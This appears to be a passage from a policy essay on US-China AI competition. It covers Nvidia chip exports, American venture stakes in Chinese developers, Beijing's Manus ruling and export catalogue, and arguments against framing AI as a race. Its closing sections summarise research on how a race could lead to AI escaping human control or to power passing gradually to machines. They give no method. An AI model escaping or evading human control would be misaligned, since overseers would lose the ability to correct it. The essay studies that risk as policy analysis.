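He told Patel that China is already close to the second, because it has plenty of chips and enough energy to make up for weaker ones by linking more of them together. Epoch AI's low estimate of Huawei's output points towards the first. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) does too, finding that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, ended up in China. Smuggling is expensive and risky, so buyers would have little reason to do it if Huawei could supply them.

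Patel thought Huang was contradicting himself by claiming both that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips are far better and that China would do just as well without them. Huang answered that people use what they have when nothing better is available, and that Nvidia's chips are better because they are easier to program. This reasonably reconciles the two claims if programming is the main difference. But if the chips are also much faster, as Patel believes, each sale gives China a real increase in computing power.

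Huang also blames policies like those Patel described for the decline of American telecoms equipment makers. Their decline is a poor precedent because Lucent, the largest of them, was in serious trouble after the telecoms crash of 2001. It merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, thirteen years before the US government put Huawei on the Entity List.

### What China does with the chips in the meantime

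Even if keeping China dependent works in the long run, China can use the chips in the meantime. Patel's example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious weaknesses in widely used software. Anthropic held back the model's public release so that companies could fix their systems. Patel argued that if a Chinese developer had reached that level first, the Chinese government could have exploited the weaknesses before anyone fixed them. More chips would also let the government run a million automated hackers instead of a thousand.

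Huang answered that China already has enough computing power to train such a model, so withholding more would not prevent it. He would rather have American and Chinese researchers agree on what not to use AI for. But Patel argued that any additional compute helps somewhat, however much China already has, by making a model arrive sooner or letting more copies of it run. Huang never estimated how much difference the additional compute would make. He instead pointed to the cost of losing the Chinese market and complained that the policy sacrifices American chipmakers "all for the benefit of one company".

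### Dependence as leverage

Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compares Nvidia's approach to a drug dealer's. He describes the strategy as hooking the customers, "and then once they're hooked up, we have power over them". Political scientists call it weaponised interdependence when a government uses its control of a shared network or supply chain to coerce those who depend on it.

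Chips are awkward to use as leverage because the US government can threaten to withhold only future deliveries and support, and a customer who expects a cutoff can stockpile.

The threat also loses force once a government has carried it out. A customer that has been cut off once will look for a second supplier, and may keep that supplier after American sales resume. Announcing the plan has a similar effect. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting and then discouraged companies from buying the H20. By December 2025 Sacks himself was saying that China was turning down Nvidia's chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. According to an August 2026 Nvidia filing cited by AsiaOne, the Chinese government was restricting purchases that the US government had licensed.

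Huang mostly talks about standards and market share rather than threats to cut off supply, which makes sense for a salesman who has to convince buyers that Nvidia will keep selling to them. But the US government can use those sales as leverage only if buyers believe it might make Nvidia stop.

### The investors' version

Few venture investors defend Chinese deals as publicly as Huang defends chip sales. Their trade body, the National Venture Capital Association, has mostly asked Treasury for clearer and narrower rules. The case for the deals is that the profits go largely to American pensions and endowments, that shareholders can see what a rival is doing, and that other investors will provide the money if Americans leave.

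The California fund paid $20 million for a tenth of a company in Hangzhou. If the company later lists at $2 billion, after new share issues have reduced the fund's stake to 8 percent, the stake will be worth $160 million. The general partners will keep a fifth of the $140 million profit, and the limited partners will receive $112 million before yearly fees. That is a good result for retired teachers, but most start-ups do much worse, and the United States gains only the amount by which the return exceeds what the same $20 million could have earned at home.

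If many other investors would readily replace American ones, Americans also have less profit to lose by staying out, because competition for the shares will raise the price until the expected return is about normal. A famous American firm may still get a bargain, because founders accept a lower offer in exchange for its advice and contacts. But Treasury wants to keep that help from Chinese companies. Venture firms face the same difficulty that Patel saw in Huang's position, because they tell founders that their help is special and so cannot easily tell Congress that anyone could replace it.

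An early investor with a board seat may learn what a rival is doing, including its budgets, hiring and planned products. A fund with one percent of Moonshot would get little beyond financial accounts, and anybody can study Moonshot's open-weight models without owning a share. Directors normally have to keep a company's secrets, so they can't simply pass what they learn to an American competitor or to the government, and a founder who suspects they might do so will tell them less. The government learns something from the notices investors must file under the current rule, but Treasury's proposed ban would end most of those notices for AI. How much useful knowledge American investors have actually gained is a separate, empirical question.

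American-owned shares in a Chinese AI developer give the US government even less leverage than chips do. The developer keeps the money it has raised, so an order to sell the shares would mostly hurt the American owner.

### The interests behind the argument

Nvidia would earn billions from freer sales, and venture firms earn fees and a share of profits from Chinese deals. Miessler (2026), in *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, accepts the point about dependence but thinks Huang refused to consider Patel's objection because Huang's pay depends on not understanding it. Opponents such as Amodei have interests too, since his company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and benefits if they are short of chips.

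Huang's credibility suffered further in November 2026, when he resigned after admitting to an affair with a woman whom press reports linked to Chinese intelligence. NVIDIA reinstated him 11 days later. Its board said input from senior US officials had convinced it that his return posed no security risk. Huang testified that he never gave the woman confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. Beijing called the allegations smears.

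As the head of a chip company, Huang would say that chip sales are good for America whether or not they are, so his opinion is weak evidence. But other people can check his reasons, and his interest in sales doesn't change how hard it is for a Chinese programmer to leave CUDA. His interest matters more when readers have only his word for a claim. For instance, when Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said "millions" and gave no source.

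Nvidia's financial interest is also a reason to check whether the dependence would last. Nvidia profits from a sale in 2027 even if the customer uses the chips to design a replacement and stops buying in 2030. The United States would then have helped a rival for three years and gained only the revenue. Nvidia's shareholders would bear very little of the resulting harm, so its executives have little reason to look for it.

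### What has to be true

The dependence argument for chips needs several things to hold together:

- Chinese chipmakers can soon fill most of the gap that a ban would leave, so that Nvidia's sales mainly replace theirs.
- Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia enough to stay when their own government wants them to leave.
- The computing power that China gains in the meantime does not give it a military or cyber advantage that outweighs the benefits to America.
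- If the aim is leverage, the US government can make a believable threat without having already driven the customers away.

The investors' version needs Americans to earn or learn more from their stakes than Chinese companies gain from having them as shareholders.

The first two conditions for chips are hard to meet together, because the better Huawei's chips become, the less reason anyone has to stay with Nvidia. Both could hold for a while if Huawei made plenty of chips that programmers disliked using. Huang thinks this is already happening, while Amodei expects China to take many years to build its own industry.

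## Beijing's case for limiting American capital

Since April 2026, the Chinese government has reportedly wanted a say in whether Chinese AI developers take American money. Americans who argue about funding these developers mostly assume that they would take it. Chinese officials worry about many of the same deals as the US Treasury, but fear different losses.

### The official argument

Chinese officials present their new rules on investment abroad as a response to foreign pressure. In an interview with the state news agency Xinhua (新华社), *司法部、国家发展改革委、商务部负责人就《国务院关于对外投资的规定》答记者问* (2026), they said that "discriminatory measures" by a few foreign governments had seriously harmed Chinese citizens and companies, and called China's own countermeasures defensive.

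Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, makes the case more bluntly in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Cui argues that certain countries hold back Chinese research while forcing China, directly or indirectly, to hand over technology. American officials have for years accused China of forcing such transfers. Analysts quoted in the same article add that China used to mostly import technology but now also exports it, so it has more to protect.

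Beijing's official reason for limiting American capital is self-reliance, which Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to pursue in AI in April 2025. The argument is strong for capital because current American rules tighten as a developer's models grow. A founder who counts on American investors could therefore lose them just when the company needs the most money for chips. Chinese officials who expect this have good reason to steer developers towards investors whom the US government can't stop.

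Treasury Secretary Bessent's talk of preserving American "technological leadership" gives some support to the charge that the US is trying to contain China. But Beijing began supporting domestic chipmakers before the American controls, so it would probably want self-reliance even if Washington relaxed them.

Chinese officials also fear that a foreign owner can carry off a company's technology and staff. Their main example is Manus.

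### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as researching a market and writing a report on it. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in China. In May 2025, the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

The US Treasury then questioned whether Benchmark's investment fell under the American rules. The computation tests did not fit the case well, because Manus ran on models that other companies had trained.

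That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, closed its Chinese offices and laid off employees. China Money Network describes the move as a way to avoid American restrictions on Chinese AI companies. The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) quotes a research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai that mockingly called it, roughly, "going abroad by taking a bath", meaning that the company was washing off its Chinese origins.

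On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was "joining Meta", according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. Meta paid more than $2 billion and planned to build Manus's agent into its products. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that the sale closed that month and that Meta then integrated Manus's operations.

China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the Manus acquisition on 8 January 2026. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's planning agency, said its office for reviewing foreign investment had prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. The announcement, reported in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), cited "laws and regulations" but gave no reasons. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *The Manus Decision* (2026), calls it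 the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

Undoing Manus's sale to Meta took months. Manus considered raising about $1 billion from outside investors to do it, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Deng's *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*. On 11 August Manus said it would become independent again and delete data that certain users had generated since the day of the Meta announcement, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). By early September the founders were running the company on their own, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

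An order like this can force the return of the shares and the deletion of the accounts, but Meta's engineers will still know what they learned in the four months before it came. Chinese officials therefore had a reason to look for rules that would apply before a company's staff left the country. They were probably also thinking about other founders. If Manus had kept Meta's money, moving to Singapore would have become an obvious plan for any Chinese start-up that wanted an American buyer.

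The US government drew a similar lesson from the same company, which led to the management test in its proposed Part 851. Both governments now agree that a company can be Chinese even if its address is in Singapore. This is awkward for founders because leaving China to satisfy American investors now draws the attention of Chinese regulators.

### Approval for American money

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported an approval requirement for Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance. Of Beijing's measures, this one affects American investors most directly and is the hardest to describe precisely.

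The Next Web noted at the time that no Chinese official had confirmed the report. The NDRC's spokesman, Li Chao, later said, "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment". Li added that foreign investment must follow Chinese rules and not harm national security. The denial and the report can both be true, because a rule that companies must get permission before accepting American investment would not require them to refuse it, and would not cover other foreign investors.

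Without a published rule, companies can't know which deals officials would approve. Suppose a developer has an American offer that might take six months to clear and a slightly worse Chinese offer that can close in three weeks. It will usually take the Chinese one, especially when state-backed funds are keen to invest. The leading developers could end up with no American money even if officials never formally rejected a deal. Officials could also relax the policy quietly, for example as part of a trade agreement, which would be harder with a published ban.

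China's securities regulator is also tightening controls on "red chip" structures, in which an offshore parent company owns a Chinese business and sells shares to foreigners, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). Moonshot's return to Chinese incorporation before its Hong Kong listing is consistent with that change.

### The outbound investment rules of July 2026

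Premier Li Qiang signed the State Council's rules on outbound investment on 5 May 2026, and they were published on 1 June and took effect on 1 July. The rules govern Chinese investors abroad, so they don't stop an American fund from buying shares in Beijing. They matter to American capital because Chinese law treats a founder living in China who sets up a company in Singapore as investing abroad.

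The definition of outbound investment is broad. An investor can be a company, another organisation or an individual resident. The investment can consist of assets, shares, loans or guarantees, if it brings ownership, control or management rights in another country. The State Council also told ministries to review the security effects of such investments and of any later transfer of the assets. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain that China previously regulated outbound investment mainly through NDRC measures, which rank below State Council rules.

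Morrison Foerster's *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026) says the rules treat sending engineers abroad, or training foreign staff there, as possible technology exports. The law firm also expects Chinese regulators to review some deals that take place wholly outside China, wherever the companies are registered, and thinks "offshore washing", the method Manus used, may stop working.

Under the new rules, officials would have had several chances to intervene before Meta acquired Manus. The founders might have had to file with the authorities when they moved assets into the Singapore company, and to get a licence for any restricted technology the engineers took with them when they moved. The government could also have reviewed the sale to Meta as a transfer of overseas assets, even though both buyer and seller were foreign companies. How early officials would act is uncertain because the ministries have yet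 to write detailed rules.

The rules also let the Chinese government retaliate if a foreign government discriminates against Chinese investors, by restricting trade with that country and sanctioning the people and organisations that took part. The Chinese government can also act against foreign companies that break off normal dealings with Chinese investors. *中国による対外投資規定の制定について* (2026), from the Japanese trade-security centre CISTEC, notes that countermeasures can reach companies in third countries. A Japanese fund that drops a Chinese partner to please the US government might therefore face penalties in China.

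### The draft export catalogue

China has long kept a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts, with far more restricted than banned, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 14 of them banned and 26 restricted. Of the 40, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine, according to the notice by 商务部 (2026), the commerce ministry. The public could comment until 15 November.

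In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript from state television, a commerce ministry spokesperson explained why China had revised its catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export. The spokesperson said the revision was routine and not aimed at any country, and that other major economies also have export controls. The spokesperson's main example was AI that writes and mutates malicious code, which criminals or other hostile groups could use to attack power grids, defence systems or government networks.

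Any government might want to keep such a tool at home, whatever it thinks of the United States. But the draft also covers large models that have no special connection with hacking. According to 荣, it would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", the legal category for the data most important to national security. It would restrict models trained on the less sensitive "important data", and also the core technology of any model that meets at least one of these tests:

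- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.
- Its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

The Chinese draft's computation limit is ten times the American limit for banning an investment, and about 30 times what DeepSeek used for V3. The American rule is meant to cover developers while they are still advancing, whereas the Chinese draft covers the few leading models. Unlike the other two tests, the top-ten test doesn't go out of date as training improves, but officials will have to choose whose ranking to use.

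The draft would also restrict agent technology that can divide a job into 20 or more steps and carry them out reliably, or coordinate at least 60 agents at once. It would restrict technology for clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips, as well as advanced chip designs, though companies could still sell the finished chips abroad.

The draft exempts any technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than two trillion parameters, but 荣 expects their open versions to be exempt. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is about as large but is closed, so it would not be. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, but anyone can already download it.

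Developers could also keep selling access to restricted models over the internet. They would need a licence to install one on a customer's servers abroad, but the procedure would be easier if they used their own overseas cloud. If Moonshot's next model were closed and as large as K3, Moonshot could sell American customers access to it from servers in China, but would need a licence before Microsoft could host it. Hosting K3 should need no licence.

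Chinese officials seem to care more about keeping the ability to build new models than about controlling those already released. This would explain why the policy exempts published technology, even though anyone who downloads K3 gets far more of Moonshot's technology than a fund with one percent of its shares. A download wins foreign users for Chinese AI and leaves Moonshot's engineers, training methods and unreleased models in Beijing, whereas a takeover could move all three to California.

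The exemption may not last for the best models. Releasing a restricted model openly would count as an export, though the ministry promises an automatic licence. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

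One part of the policy has been in force since 16 October. Companies must register before they sell or license a listed technology abroad, or before a foreigner becomes the owner or actual controller of a listed technology in China. The commerce ministry announced its assessment of the Manus sale ten days after the company announced the deal, and the rule should give it earlier warning. An ordinary minority stake would not trigger the rule, because a shareholder with one percent does not control the technology.

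### What the limits may cost China

Some Chinese scholars of venture capital accept that the American restrictions are meant to suppress Chinese technology but still regret the loss of American investors. They believe American firms played a crucial part in Chinese innovation and that domestic firms have shortcomings in helping young companies. They recommend staying open to foreign capital while building a stronger venture industry at home. The US Treasury similarly holds that an experienced investor's help is hard to replace.

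Blocking takeovers also hurts companies that never receive an American offer. Venture investors, including Chinese ones, fund start-ups partly because a large foreign company might one day buy them. Without that possibility, shares in start-ups are worth less from the beginning, and some start-ups won't find funding.

The rules could drive away the founders that officials want to keep. They will make it harder for an engineer with a team and a product in Beijing to leave, but one finishing a doctorate in California can avoid them by starting the company there, before any of its technology has been in China. Officials will see which companies they stopped from leaving, but they will have no record of those founded elsewhere because of the rules.

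Foreign observers disagree about how much will change. In a summary by China Money Network, Alicia Garcia-Herrero of the bank Natixis warns that the outbound rules could cut Europeans off from Chinese AI expertise, while James Zimmerman of the American Chamber of Commerce in China thinks it is too early to predict a major change in relations with Chinese partners. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state television, tries to ease the same worry among Chinese companies planning to expand abroad.

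### The two sets of rules compared

| | American rules | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| What officials fear losing | Their lead over China, through investors' help and money | Technology, engineers and control of companies |
| Who judges a deal | The investor, using a published test | Officials, case by case |
| Small stake in a leading private developer | Banned above the computation limit, otherwise usually notifiable | Reportedly needs approval if the buyer is American |
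| Takeover of a whole company | Exempt if it removes all Chinese ownership and the company stops counting as Chinese | Open to security review, and prohibited in the Manus case |
| Newly listed shares in Hong Kong | Mostly exempt | Available to foreigners if regulators approve the listing |
| Joint research without a stake | Outside the investment rules | Automatic licence for restricted technology in some cases |

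The two governments disagree most about takeovers. American officials have little reason to object when an American company buys a Chinese one outright and moves its engineers to California, because the United States gains their know-how. For Chinese officials, that is the worst outcome. They have less to fear from an early investor who offers money and advice in return for a tenth of the shares, though such deals worry the US Treasury most.

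American and Chinese restrictions overlap on private stakes in China's leading developers. If an American fund wanted to buy one percent of Moonshot, current US rules would either forbid the deal or require the fund to report it, depending on how much computation Moonshot has used. Under the reported Chinese policy, Moonshot would also need approval before accepting the investment. The fund might therefore not get its shares even if the US government dropped its rules.

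### What Beijing's refusal is evidence of

Some Americans may see Beijing's limits as an argument for investing. If Chinese officials don't want American shareholders, perhaps those shareholders were helping the United States. In a strict race, the US government should refuse a deal when *b*, the gain to China, is larger than *a*, the gain to America, and the Chinese government should refuse when *a* is larger. If both refuse the same deal, they can't both be right, so at least one of them is turning down an advantage.

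But both governments could refuse a deal even if neither believes the other side would gain more from it. Officials get blamed for approving a deal that later leaks technology, but not for blocking one that would have gone well. Chinese officials may also want more control over their own companies, or something to trade away in negotiations. When Chinese money is plentiful, American money adds so little that even a small risk of a leak is reason enough to refuse it.

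Beijing's limits are weak evidence that American stakes in Chinese AI developers help the United States on balance. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the stakes help, and that Chinese officials would limit them with a probability of 80 percent if they do and 60 percent if they don't. Learning of the limits should raise that person's estimate from 50 percent to about 57 percent.

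The Chinese government accepted American venture capital for two decades, when Chinese start-ups had few other sources of money and experienced investors, and tightened its policy once they had more. This timing suggests that *b* has shrunk more than *a* has grown, which fits the view that American money used to help China a good deal and now helps its best-known developers less.

The Manus order is clearer evidence of what Chinese officials fear, because they accepted bad publicity and a messy separation to undo a sale that had already closed. They had an obvious reason, since Meta was acquiring the whole company, including its engineers.

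## The case against treating AI as a race

American and Chinese officials now block some of the same deals, partly because each side fears what the other would gain. Some critics think it is a mistake to describe AI as a race at all. One group says that the description is false, or will come true only because governments act on it, and that it wastes useful ties between the two countries. Another group thinks a race is quite possible and fears that the winner could not control the AI it had built. Neither group wants the United States to race, but they would give different advice to an American who wants to buy shares in Moonshot.

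### How the framing spread in Washington

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race began with that plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and companies soon used those fears in lobbying. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software to the military, cited China when asking for more Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's annual AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

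In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed its chip controls in October 2022. After ChatGPT appeared a month later, senior officials grew more worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work. Many came to believe that the first country to build it would permanently dominate the others.

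US officials kept describing AI as a race after the change of president, but their policy changed. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, took winning to mean that the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad. Officials have therefore used the same framing to defend both withholding chips from China and selling them, so a government can't work out from the framing alone how to beat China.

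Companies have also cited the race to argue against regulation at home. In 2024 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, including as a reason to relax copyright rules. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had told US intelligence officials as early as 2017 that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, a claim that one official later decided was a sales pitch.

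CSET searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019 for descriptions of AI as a contest. The number of articles with such descriptions grew, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan. CSET also counted rivalry between companies, which may explain part of the early peak. The count ends too early to test what Transformer reports about the Biden and Trump years. The study does support the claim about who promoted the framing, because the Americans who most often used it to call for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

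This history is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't refute it, because a company can profit from a true warning. The critics also have financial ties. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET and the think tank RAND, both of which appear in its account as influences on Biden's policy.

### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, calls the race narrative a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him arguing that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

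Published Chinese policy offers fairly good evidence that China is not racing to build AGI. The country's main AI strategy, called AI+, aims to spread AI through industry and never mentions AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop it. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, a step that a state project to build AGI would need. Transformer also compares the roughly $2 billion raised by Zhipu, now Z.ai, with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, but that comparison is weaker now that DeepSeek has raised almost $16 billion in one round.

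Chinese leaders do talk about AI as a contest between great powers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 that China must occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. The critics therefore have good support only for a narrower claim, that there is no public sign of Beijing rushing to build superintelligence in order to dominate everyone else, though published plans would not reveal a secret programme.

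In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) object to the race metaphor. The race to the moon ended when somebody landed there, but they see no comparable finish line in AI. They also argue that a leader's progress often helps its rivals advance. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept most of the method secret. But the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where the advantage lies in factories and manufacturing skill. They think an American lead in AI is worth having, but that the government should weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, as it does with medicines or cars.

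### How a race could make itself

*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) explains how the belief in a race could produce one. American companies tell their government that whoever leads in AI will hold permanent power over everyone else, and Chinese leaders hear this too. If they believe it, they have reason to spend heavily on catching up, to steal American models, or to stop the Americans by disrupting the supply of chips from Taiwan. Americans then see China's response and conclude that they were right to worry.

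Arbel and Tokson describe this as a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look like threats to the other. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race*, a paper from Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly warns that the language of a race is changing how people in both countries understand the relationship. There is also a little direct evidence. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the Washington think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant there said the plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety rules.

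One remark at a conference is weak evidence. The effect of American rhetoric is also hard to separate from that of American chip controls, which came in the same years. Some of the rivalry predates both, since Beijing was funding its chip industry before 2022.

Even so, the two countries have begun to look more like racers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, listed signs that no race was yet under way: governments invested little in the most advanced systems, talent still moved between countries, and many leading models were open. In 2026 Beijing proposed export limits on its most capable models and discussed restricting foreign access to them, while Washington proposed to ban investment in all Chinese AI. Werner's argument predicts these changes, but so does the view that the race was always real.

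### Giving up safety rules to win

Abiri asks whether a country would become safer by dropping its AI rules to win, rather than whether the rivalry is real. Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters hold that each month gained is worth more to national security than the safety a rule would provide, so the country should win first and regulate afterwards. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth making a similar claim, that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment (AI that does not quite do what its makers intend). Abiri argues that the policy makes sense only if three premises are all true.

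America's lead in AI appears to have narrowed, which weakens the first assumption, that a lead lasts. On a public site where users vote between chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, despite America's large lead in computing power. Votes on everyday questions may miss differences on hard tasks, but the Chinese model Kimi K3 also came close to the best American models in July 2026.

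The next premise is that safety rules slow developers down a lot. Abiri answers with cases from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets firms try out new products under supervision, which cut the time to authorisation by about 40 percent. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. But these cases compare good regulation with slower regulation, while supporters of deregulation want to compare it with no regulation. Abiri also makes the fair point that Chinese developers face strict rules too, and gives the example of Baidu, which held back its chatbot ERNIE for about six months while Chinese regulators finished a security assessment. But this example supports the premise, because half a year is a long delay if leads last only months.

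The last premise is that being first brings more security than hasty development destroys. Abiri sorts the dangers by when they might arrive: disinformation and cyberattacks within about a year, help with biological weapons within one to three years, and after that, systems that nobody controls. The remedies mostly depend on governments, which have to require labels that record where a video came from, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and tests of models before release. Deregulation removes these protections, and China's models would not replace them.

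If, as Abiri's evidence suggests, AI abilities spread between countries within months, an American rule that keeps a dangerous model off the market works only until a foreign developer releases a similar one. Checks on DNA orders are less vulnerable to this problem because they can stop an attacker whichever model gave the instructions. The quick spread of AI is a good argument against racing, but it is also a reason to doubt how much one country can achieve by regulating models on its own.

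The title *Mutually Assured Deregulation* refers to what happens when both countries reason this way. In 2023, Chinese regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI, though they kept security assessments and strict content controls. Each government can cite the other's leniency to justify its own.

### The decision matrix

Critics who fear a loss of control take the promoters' claims about AI more seriously than Arbel and Tokson do. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), for example, argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this case most explicitly. They say a country is racing if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's developers.

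People who favour racing usually assume that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. They usually also assume that national security depends on who gets this advantage, and that the rival is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant all four assumptions and then revise the payoffs one at a time. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country. Its rival faces the same payoffs.

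| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, a country that races alone can dominate the other. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, yet both would prefer neither racing to both racing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

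The dangers of a race then reduce the payoff when both countries race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several, including preventive war, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Alignment research would not prevent any of these, because they can happen even if every system obeys its owner. Racing also weakens alignment research. A test that reveals a dangerous system is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives.

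Racing alone is worth one point less because the winner might not dominate, for instance if its rival stole the model or sabotaged the data centre. Mutual restraint is worth two points more because countries that hold back could also share safety research, agree on rules and deter cheating. The result is a stag hunt, a game in which each country does best by holding back if it expects the other to do the same.

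Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters. Even so, the table shows how much depends on the final row. In the second row racing still pays better whatever the rival does, and in the third it is never worse than holding back. Showing that a race is dangerous is therefore not enough. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. With the final numbers, holding back is the better choice if

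*q* × (5 − 3) > (1 − *q*) × (1 − 0),

which means that *q* must be above one third. If cooperation raised the payoff of mutual restraint only to 3.5, *q* would have to be above two thirds.

The figures may understate the danger because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. The payoff when both sides race might then be below zero, and holding back could be right even against a rival that races. But a rival racing alone could also lose control of its AI, so the payoff of zero for holding back while the rival races would have to be lowered too.

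### Losing, fighting and losing control

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race would bring three risks. The first, that the United States might lose, is their weakest argument against racing, because a country that stays out can fall behind too.

The second risk is war. Commanders who fear being too slow may hand more decisions to machines, perhaps even some about nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. A government that expects its rival to gain an overwhelming lead might attack before that happens. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over a computing project. They consider the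 danger more serious in a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories.

The third risk Rendall and colleagues describe is that nobody wins because the AI escapes human control. Building AGI is quicker without regard to safety, so a race favours the least careful developer. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for researchers in the two countries to work on safety together. The probability of losing control is disputed, and Rendall and colleagues base their argument more on the size of the possible loss than on any estimate of its probability.

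Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger in 2024, arguing that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for safety work and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if China doesn't attack as it falls behind and the American government wants to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to. The lead would also have to be long enough, since a country three months ahead can spend at most three months on extra safety work before its rival catches up.

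### If China races anyway

If the United States held back for a year and China did not, China would have the stronger systems and might lose control of them just as an American developer might. The United States would have given up its lead for very little safety.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain its rival would race regardless. They deny that any government can be that certain, and they argue that American restraint would make Chinese racing less likely. That is plausible, but the calculation above also requires that the chance of China holding back be above some threshold, and that Americans have a way to find out whether it is.

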